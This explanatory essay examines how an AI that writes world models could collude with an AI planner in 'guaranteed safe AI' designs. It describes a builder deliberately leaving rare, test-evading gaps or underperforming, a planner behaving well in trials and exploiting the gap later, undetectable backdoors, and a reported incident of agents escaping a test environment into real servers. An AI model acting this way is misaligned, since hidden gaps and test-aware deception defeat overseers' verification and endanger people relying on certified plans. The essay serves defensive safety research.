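# Collusion between AI systems that build world models and the AI planners optimized against them

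## How world models, planners and verifiers work together

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe divide a task between AI systems with different jobs. One AI system, the builder, writes a world model, which is a mathematical description, often a runnable program, of how the world responds to an AI system's actions. Another, the planner, searches for the best plan according to that world model. Before anyone carries out the plan, a small program called the verifier checks a proof that the plan is safe. These proposals are attractive because people can rely on the plan without having to understand or trust the planner, however capable it is, as long as they trust the verifier, the world model, and the definition of "safe".

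The proof, however, applies only to the world model. If the builder deliberately leaves out a danger and the planner steers into it, the harm happens even though the proof is valid. That would be collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems against the purpose for which the designers separated their roles. The two systems could collude with or without exchanging messages.

### A guarantee relative to a model

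*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of designs the name "guaranteed safe AI". The paper argues that finding one dangerous output in testing shows that an AI system is dangerous, but a clean record proves little about untested inputs. It instead proposes a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model) and a verifier.

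Formally, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system observes. It returns a set because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody can responsibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. The model lists those possibilities instead, and the plan has to be safe under each. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. The safety specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or bounds *ψ(π, m)*. If the result falls in a permitted range, the guarantee holds. In the best case, the guarantee rests on a full proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow sound upper bounds on the probability of harm and some weaker estimates.

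The expression *ψ(π, m)* does not refer to reality. The definition separately says that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of including too many possibilities. The verifier does not check whether the model meets this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to discount the safety guarantee for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent over a thousand steps. The bound also requires *ε* to hold in the situations the planner chooses, which may be quite unlike those in which it was measured.

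Software researchers describe the same limit. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between an environment model and the deployment environment the "model gap". They argue that a sound proof can establish that a program meets its requirements in every situation the model allows, but does not reduce the model gap. In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) list four things a safety proof depends on but cannot itself establish: a sound verifier, a consistent mathematical theory, definitions that mean what people take them to mean, and a model that fits the deployed system.

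Kang and Kim's example of the last is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had treated the environment's package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make the real registry send its own requests. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that the environment was safe under the testers' assumptions would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

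### From the model to the running plan

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller for a large bank of batteries. The example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but the application is realistic. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) names real-time power dispatch as a candidate application and says that energy storage makes it especially complex.

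Work begins with the world model. The builder reads data sheets, engineering papers and measurements, and writes equations for charge, demand, prices and the temperature of the cells. Say that the controller acts every five minutes and that the air is at 25 degrees Celsius. The builder writes that cells in use warm by one degree per step and lose a tenth of their temperature difference with the air:

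next temperature = *T* + 1 − 0.1 × (*T* − 25)

This figure is about right for ordinary use. But the builder has left out that the cells heat up much faster, by five degrees per step, when the controller rapidly alternates between charging and discharging them.

The operator and the regulator then agree on a safety specification that no cell may ever exceed 55 degrees. Before a planner may use a world model, the model must pass an acceptance test, which compares it with data or with a reference. The operator compares this model with last year's logs. Last year the batteries charged at night and discharged in the evening, so the model fits the logs and passes.

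The planner then searches for the policy that earns the most. The grid pays well for fast responses, and the world model predicts that rapid alternation adds no heat, so the planner chooses a policy that alternates at full power for hours.

The proof of safety is simple. Kang and Kim describe the usual form of such proofs as an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Here, "the temperature is at most 35 degrees" can serve as the invariant. The cells start below 35. If a cell is at 35, the equation adds one degree and subtracts one, and a cooler cell also ends the step at 35 or below. Since the limit is 55, no cell ever exceeds it, and the verifier correctly accepts.

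Once the controller starts running, five degrees of heating per step pushes the temperature towards 75 degrees, where cooling would balance heating. Cells that start at 35 degrees pass the limit on the seventh step, after thirty-five minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares readings with the world model during operation, and a backup controller that can bring the batteries to a safe state. Whether these act in time depends on what they monitor.

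### Why an AI system would write the model

An engineer who knows batteries would probably have caught that omission, which is a reason to have people write the model instead of an AI system. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. But an AI system that deals with human users, an economy or an ecosystem needs a model of those too, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write sufficiently accurate ones by hand. *The Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, includes world models with formal guarantees but concedes that they "remain challenging to construct".

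Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of getting a world model into levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world sit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans.
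- Level 3: the model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

They place programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. So if a builder produces equations faster than the experts can read them, the model does not reach Level 3, even if each line is readable.

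Language models already do this work on a small scale. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a growing practice in which a language model writes code that serves as the world model, so people can inspect and replay it separately from the AI system that wrote it. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models write the rules of games as Python programs. The programs had to reproduce every move in a sample of random games before a standard search algorithm used them to plan. All the runs together cost about two dollars. Going from board games to a power grid is a big step, but the experiment already had a builder, an acceptance test and a planner.

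One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument gives good reason to think that a capable builder could write an accurate model, but it doesn't show that the builder would write down everything it knows. That gap matters most when the builder is a dangerous AI system.

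### One model in several roles

Dalrymple's thesis, version 1.1, proposed a "gatekeeper" with three AI components, each made from a pretrained frontier model (one of the most capable general models of the day). The components would be made by "forking" the model, which means copying it and training each copy further in a different way. One component would write the world model and help define the safety specification. Another would search for proofs. The third was a training process that would turn a powerful frontier model into a controller simple enough to verify. Forking was a natural choice because pretraining had already given the model most of the knowledge that each role needs. However, it also puts the builder, prover and planner in one model family, which may make it easier for them to coordinate.

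Dalrymple proposed that teams of humans audit the builder's mathematical models, which would act as the "root of trust" for everything certified on top of them. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier sketch of the design that Dalrymple published under the name davidad, described AI "modellers" doing most of the writing and people doing something closer to code review.

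In the same sketch, davidad thought that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and large ensembles of AI systems. In an unconstrained game between just two systems, davidad expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they became superintelligent. As a second defence, davidad proposed using AI systems only to speed up algorithms whose correctness does not depend on them. This works for the prover, because a bad hint can waste time but cannot make a false proof pass. It does not work for the builder, because the world model it produces determines what the proof is about.

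ARIA has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, reports that ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann gives a second reason for the change: early international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists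 eight new projects that share £22 million of the programme's £59 million.

The plan no longer includes the forks, but the reason to worry about them remains. An organisation that runs a fleet of agents on whichever frontier model is currently best will use the same model as both builder and planner unless somebody decides otherwise. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit with particular care. The world model is one of those assumptions. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI systems can help with this work, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

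### Three ways to leave something out

A gap is a place where the world model rules out something that can happen in reality. The battery model, for example, rules out cells above 35 degrees. The same faulty equation could have arisen in quite different ways.

This could be an honest error. Perhaps the builder had only measurements from slow charging, fitted an equation to them, and did not know that rapid alternation was different. Aguilar Martín's game programs contain errors of this kind, where the language model left out a rare rule it had not been given. More data or a fuller task description may help an honest builder.

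The missing heat could be deliberate underperformance by the builder alone. The builder knows about the heating but does worse work than it can, perhaps to hide how capable it is or because it wants the project to fail. Its reasons don't involve a planner, so if one later runs into the missing heat, that is a side effect. Such a builder might just as well write a model so pessimistic that no plan passes, or one so vague that the operator gives up on it.

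It could also be a coordinated gap, which the builder leaves on purpose for a later planner to use. The builder knows about the heating, expects the acceptance test to miss it, and expects a planner to find rapid alternation worthwhile. This is harder than doing bad work, because the builder has to choose an omission that reviewers will miss but a planner will find, even though the builder and planner may never communicate. For full collusion, the planner must also recognise the gap and choose to use it when it could have avoided or reported it.

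The overheated cells and the equation would look the same in all three cases. The planner's behaviour does not distinguish the cases either, because a planner that is not cooperating with any other system may still find the omission by searching for the plan that scores best.

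## How a planner turns an error in the world model into a real failure

A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan tends to find plans that score well because the world model is wrong. This can happen even if the planner doesn't recognise the errors and nobody put them there on purpose. A builder that wants to cause harm can therefore leave an error in the model and rely on an honest planner to find it.

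### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even if a world model's scores are right on average, the plan with the highest score is likely to be overrated, because being overrated helps a plan get the highest score. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, although that plan is also worth 0. With 10,000 plans, the highest score will be about 3.9, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its real value.

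The problem gets worse when the model is more accurate in some situations than in others. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 plans resemble normal operation, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten involve situations with little data, where the standard deviation is 5. The planner will rank one of those ten plans first about 95 percent of the time, although they make up only 1 percent of the total. In the battery example, rapid alternation is one of these unusual plans, and the missing heat makes it look better than it is.

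Errors in the other direction do less harm. If the model exaggerates how hot the cells get under a safe plan, the operator loses some income, but nothing overheats.

The verifier does not solve this problem. It rejects every plan that is dangerous according to the world model, so if the safety specification is right, any dangerous plan that passes was proved safe only because of an error in the model. When more dangerous plans are also more profitable, as they are when the grid pays for fast responses, the most profitable plan that passes may well be a dangerous one.

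### Longer searches and worse plans

Researchers first met the problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns a model of its environment and uses it to decide how to act. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with bringing the approach into mainstream deep learning in 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside a learned simulation, or "dream", and then moved them to the real environment. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase "model exploitation" caught on after that work, although researchers wrote about exploiting a model's uncertainty as early as 1996.

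In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran standard search algorithms on published world models that had learned from images, and observed errors in the models turn into real failures. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The algorithm tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, tries new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

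The plan reached the goal in 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30 rounds, and 28 percent after 60. Over the same rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal. The optimizer's curse has the same explanation. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model underestimates how far from the goal it will end, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind.

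Nobody had planted these errors. In this task, the bad plans exploited training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Limiting actions to the range that the training data covers helped somewhat, reducing the final plan's failure rate on problems that an earlier plan had solved from 52 percent to 37 percent. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the limit did not reduce this failure rate, because the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model got wrong. The battery example works the same way, since the logs include charging and discharging but not rapid switching between them.

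The effect varies a lot. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search algorithm. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

Planning with a bad enough model can be worse than not planning. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) simulated a software team that has to ship work without piling up bugs and technical debt. A planner that looked three steps ahead using an AI-written program scored 7.5, the same as a planner that used the true rules. When a language model predicted each next state instead, the planner scored 0. A simple heuristic with no model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8.

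The score of 0 is hard to interpret. Whenever the language model's reply was not a readable state, the software assumed that nothing had changed, and Schwoebel and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If the planner failed because of unreadable replies, it did not exploit an error in the world model. That planner also looked only two steps ahead because the predictions were slow. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that, whatever the cause, planning did worse than not planning, which is true of this setup.

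Their comparison of five models trained on 10,000 recorded steps is better evidence, because these models do not reply in text. Planning with two of them gave negative scores, −7.4 and −2.6, while the other three gave 5.6 or 5.7. Schwoebel and colleagues say the negative scores arise because looking ahead drives the agent into states missing from the model's training data.

Exploitable errors are nearly impossible to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while reality ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, any model whose scores vary at all either ranks every policy exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. But the two policies could differ by a tiny amount, and the paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem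 also does not show that a planner would find these reversals.

### A missing rule that random tests did not catch

In a design with an acceptance test, an error can do damage only if it survives the test. Aguilar Martín studied how this can happen, using a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves by the two sides combined, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, the game would be a draw. The rule decides only about 2.5 percent of games when both sides move at random, because most end sooner or with equal pieces, but it decides about half when planners play.

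The acceptance test checks a model against a sample of random games. If the extra rule decides none of those games, a model without the rule passes with 100 percent accuracy. Such a model is also right about over 98 percent of the positions the planner visits, because the rule affects only a few positions at the very end, but those positions decide who wins. A model without the rule has no penalty for being a piece behind at move 100, so the planner has too little reason to protect its pieces.

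To measure the effect of the missing rule alone, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that omitted it but otherwise matched the true rules. A planner using this program played 2,400 games against a planner using the true rules, with equal time to search. It won 0.404 of the games, counting a draw as half a win. In the baseline, where both planners used the true rules, the figure was 0.495. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515, do not overlap. Aguilar Martín calls the difference of 0.091 the play cost.

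The same thing happened when an AI system wrote the world model. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that lacked the extra rule. Nine passed the acceptance test, each on a sample with no games decided by the missing rule. Planners using these nine programs won 34.5% of their games, against a baseline of 49.9%. This drop of 15.4 percentage points was larger than the drop with the handwritten program, probably because the AI-written programs had other small faults too. When GPT-5.4-mini had the full rulebook, all 20 programs passed and the drop was 2.4 percentage points.

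Aguilar Martín had to look hard for a rule like this. In an earlier experiment with three small games whose rules were complete, including the chess-like game without the extra rule, the programs that passed the test were right about practically every position the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. Similarly, in a trial of six special rules, mostly in Connect Four, rules that a planner could use to win also came up regularly in random play. So the experiment with the missing rule shows that a dangerous omission can pass a test, but not how common such omissions are.

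Errors in the world model are probably more common in complicated worlds. Schwoebel and colleagues had a small language model write programs for worlds with more and more interacting rules. The programs' accuracy on the test cases fell from 100 percent with four rules to 15 percent with sixteen. Today's best models would do much better, but a power grid has far more than sixteen rules.

More data did not fix the omission. Each sample contained 200 random games, and each round of corrections used new samples, so the missing rule was almost certain to come up. Yet all 40 programs that two GPT-5.4 models wrote still lacked it. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had not included the correct results, added them, and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 programs still lacked the rule. A builder that keeps leaving something out after seeing counterexamples is therefore not necessarily doing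 so on purpose.

In the task with the two rooms, the search went wrong because the model's errors made bad plans look good. In these games, good play leads the planner to move 100 even without the omission, since planners with the correct rules also play many long games. Random tests seldom reach that move. In both cases, the planner relies on a part of the model that the test barely checked.

### How often a test misses an omission

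Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the harm to expect. Let *r* be the chance that one random trial triggers the omitted rule, and let *N* be the number of independent trials in the acceptance test. One trial misses the rule with probability 1 − *r*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*. If the omission gets through, the planner pays the play cost. This gives:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*

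In the chess-like game, *r* is 0.0253, so a test with 40 trials misses the rule with probability 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36 percent. Multiplying that by the 0.091 loss in win rate gives an expected harm of about 0.033, or roughly three wins lost per hundred games.

For the batteries, suppose the operator tests the model on 2,000 randomly chosen hours of operation, and rapid alternation happens by accident in one hour out of 10,000. Then *r* is 0.0001, and the test misses the extra heat with probability 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. If overheating would do £1 million of damage and the planner is sure to use rapid alternation, the expected harm is about £820,000. An engineer who looked only at the logs might estimate the risk at £100 an hour, which is £1 million multiplied by one in 10,000. That estimate is too low because the planner uses rapid alternation every day, while the logs contain it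 only as a rare accident.

The formula gives these chances of missing an omission:

| Chance that one trial reveals the omission | Missed by 40 trials | Missed by 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | almost never |
| 1 in 40 | 36% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.96% | 98% |

It takes about 4.6/*r* trials to bring the chance of a miss down to 1 percent. That is about 180 games for the chess-like game, but 46,000 hours for the batteries, or more than five years of operation. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials. If a battery follows the same routine every day, a thousand hours of logs contain much less information than a thousand independent trials.

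The formula is most useful if the play cost stays about the same when *r* changes. Aguilar Martín checked this by varying the move limit. Raising it from 30 to 100 moves cut the share of random games that reached the limit from 44 to 7 percent. In games between planners, the share stayed between 18 and 28 percent, with no clear trend. So an omission can show up much less often in tests without showing up less often in use.

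Aguilar Martín also proves that the play cost cannot exceed the probability that the planner's search reaches the faulty part of the model at least once during a game, so an omission that the search never reaches does no harm.

### When the builder chooses the omission

With an honest builder, *r* is a matter of luck. Some of its mistakes will be rare, but many will be common enough for the test to catch. A builder that wants to do harm can choose, from many possible omissions, one that is both rare in tests and harmful in use. If it expects 2,000 trials, an omission that shows up in one trial out of 39,000 will pass 95 percent of the time. If the test is ten times as long, the builder only needs an omission ten times as rare to have the same chance of passing.

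The test still has some value against a dishonest builder if the operator draws the trials after the builder has handed over the model. An omission that shows up in more than 3/*N* of trials (0.15 percent for 2,000 trials) then has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. A pass is therefore good evidence that errors are rare in trials like those the operator ran, but not that they will be rare once the planner chooses the actions.

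The builder's choice is also limited, because a gap is useful only in situations that ordinary operation seldom reaches but a good plan does. Aguilar Martín found no such situation in Connect Four, but constructed one in an artificial game called Beacon, where 2,000 random games miss the faulty part 97 percent of the time and a competent planner always reaches it. A power grid probably offers more such situations than a board game, and a capable builder may know them better than the people who write the tests. Testing the model on the planner's own plans would help, because it checks the model where the planner will use it.

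### Why an average error rate is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for imperfect models by putting the chance that a proven plan is safe over *n* steps at (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* or more, but this discount has the same problem. The calculation is correct if *ε* is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given everything that has happened so far, under the policy that the planner actually chose. The chance of completing all *n* steps without an error is then a product of *n* factors, each at least 1 − *ε*.

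But an operator usually measures *ε* by averaging over ordinary operation, before the planner has chosen anything. Suppose the battery model is wrong only when the controller alternates rapidly, which in ordinary operation happens in one five-minute step out of 10,000. A day has 288 steps, so with *ε* = 0.0001 the formula gives a probability of at least 97 percent that the plan is safe for a day. If the planner then alternates at every step, the model is wrong every time, so the correct value of *ε* is 1 and the formula no longer provides any guarantee.

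The formula suits a model that makes new random errors at each step, as a language model does when it predicts one state after another. A program makes its errors in fixed places. The battery program is always right about slow charging and always wrong about rapid alternation, so its error rate depends on the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, where they say that which parts of the model matter most depends on where the planner searches. In the chess-like game, the missing rule decided about twenty times as large a share of planned games as of random ones, and the corresponding factor for the batteries is 10,000.

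One could use the worst error instead of the average. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for planners that collect a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let *d* be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones. It ranges from 0 for a perfect model to 1. Let *t* be the largest ranking mistake that the designers are willing to accept, measured in total reward. The model is then sure to avoid bigger mistakes if the planner looks no further ahead than

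*H* = ½ × [1 + *t* + √((1 − *t*)² + 4*t*/*d*)]

*H* is an effective number of steps, since later rewards count for less. If *d* is 0.001 and *t* is 1, *H* is about 33.

This limit holds even for a planner that searches for errors, because it does not depend on where the planner goes. For the same reason, one large error anywhere in the model makes it useless. The battery model predicts a definite but wrong temperature after rapid alternation, so *d* is 1 and *H* drops to 2 steps. The operator would also have to know the worst error to use the formula, and a builder that hid the error would not report it.

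Dalrymple and colleagues set a more promising requirement, that a world model should include too many possibilities rather than too few. If the model had allowed for the extra heat, the proof would have failed, however unlikely the heat was in ordinary use. But this works only if the builder includes the heat in the model.

### What collusion would add

None of these experiments involved collusion. In the two-room task, the search algorithm only minimised a predicted cost, and Aguilar Martín's planner was a standard game-playing search. A malicious builder can therefore do a lot of damage without a partner, by leaving an error in the world model that an ordinary planner will find and exploit. Measures that only stop the two systems from communicating would not prevent this.

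Cooperation would help with gaps that are too rare for a search to find. The battery planner can discover rapid alternation gradually, because alternating slightly faster earns slightly more. Suppose instead that a gap opens only after one sequence of ten actions, with four options for each, and that no part of the sequence earns anything extra by itself. That allows about a million sequences. A search that tried 9,000 of them at random, which is how many Tian and colleagues' algorithm tries in 30 rounds, would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding the right one. Random acceptance tests would almost never find it either.

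A planner can make little use of a gap like that unless it knows where to look. The builder could tell it, or the planner could work out which gap the builder was likely to choose. A planner that knows enough about batteries might also notice on its own that the model was missing something.

Cooperation could also matter if the planner has to behave well in tests and use the gap only later. An ordinary optimizer will use a gap in trial runs too if that improves its score. An operator who first tried the plan on a few spare batteries would see them overheat and could correct the model. To get past such a trial, the planner would have to accept a lower score, remember the gap, and recognise when the trial was over. A planner with its own aims could do this alone after finding an accidental error, but a cooperating builder would make it easier by supplying a gap that the planner could recognise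 and that was likely to survive the tests.

This difference in behaviour could help investigators. If a planner never exploited an error in the world model during trials, even though doing so would have raised its score, and then exploited it in real operation with the same model and search settings, ordinary optimization would be a poor explanation.

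## Where a deliberate gap can sit and why a valid proof does not reveal it

The proof applies only to the world model and cannot show what the model leaves out, so an auditor who suspects a gap has to compare the model with the real world.

### When a proof carries over to reality

A world model is sound if, for every state and action, it allows every next state that can really follow, so any gap makes it unsound. If the model gives probabilities, the set of distributions it returns must include the real one. A model that puts the chance of brake failure at one in a million when it is really one in a hundred is therefore unsound, even though it includes brake failure.

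Dalrymple and colleagues formalize this condition as a "sound abstraction". Their definition accounts for models describing the world coarsely, for example by rounding a robot's position to the nearest centimetre. One can get a description of the world one step later either by letting the world take the step and describing the result, or by describing the present and letting the model take the step. The model is a sound abstraction if the second way allows every description that the first can produce.

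A safety proof carries over to reality if the model is sound, meaning that it allows the real starting state and every real step after it. Whatever happens is then one of the histories that the proof covers. A single gap is enough to break this guarantee, because once the world enters a state that the model ruled out, the proof no longer applies, even to later steps that the model describes correctly.

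Leaving a possibility out of the world model cannot make a proof that a plan is safe fail, because the verifier checks the plan against every possibility in the model, and a gap leaves it less to check. In the extreme case, a model that allows no next state makes every plan provably safe, because nothing can happen in it. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no useful plan passes. A useful model therefore has to rule things out, and somebody has to check that the things it rules out cannot happen in the world.

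Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a proof of soundness only for their Level 4 models, which rest on the laws of physics, and expect the proof to take immense computation. They note that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. For most models, observations can never fully confirm soundness, though a single one can disprove it.

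### Five places to look

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or robots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent controls a robot that travels at 3 metres per second and takes one second and 1.5 metres to stop. In the model, workers walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, so a worker can come at most 1.5 metres closer while the robot brakes. The verifier accepts a proof that the robot never hits anyone while moving, as long as it starts braking when a person is 3 metres away.

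The model may lack a variable or a causal path. If it has no variable for whether the floor is wet, the proof is still valid, but only for dry floors. Nobody can write a safety specification about wet floors either, because the specification has to use the model's terms. The battery model similarly lacks a causal path from rapid alternation to extra heat. A pair of measurements that start from the same modelled state and end differently could expose the gap. For example, two cells might start at the same temperature and power, but only the rapidly alternating one heats up.

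Even a model that works well can have this kind of gap. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the planner needs to choose the safe action. A model may therefore contain everything the task requires but lack a fact needed for safety. A list of hazards drawn up by people who have not seen the model would help an auditor notice what is missing.

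Human or natural behaviour may vary more than the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours instead. This works only if the set is wide enough. If a worker runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, the robot hits them about half a second after it starts braking, while still moving at 1.6 metres per second. The safety proof is still valid because it covers only people who walk. To expose the gap, an auditor needs records of extreme rather than average behaviour, such as reports of accidents and near misses. A dishonest builder that has seen the test data can set the model's speed limit for people just above the fastest worker in it.

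The model's stated range of validity may also include places that nobody has checked. In Delgrange's example, the agent trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it. The verifier could refuse to certify the shortcut if the stated range covered only the main corridor, but it will prove the shortcut safe if the range covers the whole warehouse. An auditor can find such a gap by comparing the places the plan visits with the places the data came from.

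A wrong parameter is probably the easiest fault to find, because somebody can measure it. Suppose the builder took the braking figure from an empty robot, and a full load halves the braking force. The loaded robot then needs two seconds and 3 metres to stop, during which a worker can walk another 3 metres, so the safe distance is 6 metres. The verifier's proof that 3 metres is enough is still valid, because it assumes the builder's figure. An auditor can decide what to measure first by changing each parameter slightly and checking whether the proof still works. The auditor also has to change several parameters at once, because small errors can compound. If five factors multiply together and each is 8 percent too favourable, the result is 47 percent too favourable, although each error alone might look like measurement noise.

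The last place for a gap is a learned component inside an otherwise readable model. The warehouse program might use a neural network to find people in camera images. The network appears in the program as a single line, and the auditor learns almost nothing from reading it. The verifier usually has to assume that the network is accurate to within some margin, so it proves only that the robot hits nobody if the network detects everyone. Testing on more images can expose ordinary mistakes but may miss deliberately hidden ones.

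### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on special inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly and get the answer it wants.

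"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that backdoors can escape two kinds of audit. In the first, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, any model can carry a backdoor, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input where the altered model differs from the original. In the second, the auditor can also see all the weights and training data. Backdoors can still be undetectable, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on a technique called random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. It also needs the stronger assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about hidden patterns in random graphs are hard for every efficient algorithm.

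The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and its other findings strengthened the case for them. The backdoor result relies on lattices without the extra structure, so the reported attack does not undermine it.

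An undetectable backdoor does not necessarily give the company that planted it an advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that with the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, an outsider without the key can fool the model at least as well as the company can. Their own result fixes this and covers many deep networks. It gives whoever trained the network a way to find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which nobody else can do efficiently. For sufficiently large networks of the right shape, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. But the result requires a random, fixed first layer, later layers that do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Bogdanov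 and colleagues also mention work that covers some language models, but say its methods are far too inefficient for practical use.

A builder that can influence only the labels in the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on those examples and learn the rule the same way the model did. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this result. The attack and the reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both failed when it was hard to learn.

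This gives operators a reason to train learned components themselves, with their own inputs and random numbers, and let the builder supply at most the labels. It does not show whether a backdoor exists. To find out, operators would also need examples of triggers, which are hard to get if the builder has made them rare.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to handwashing, which removes germs one cannot see.

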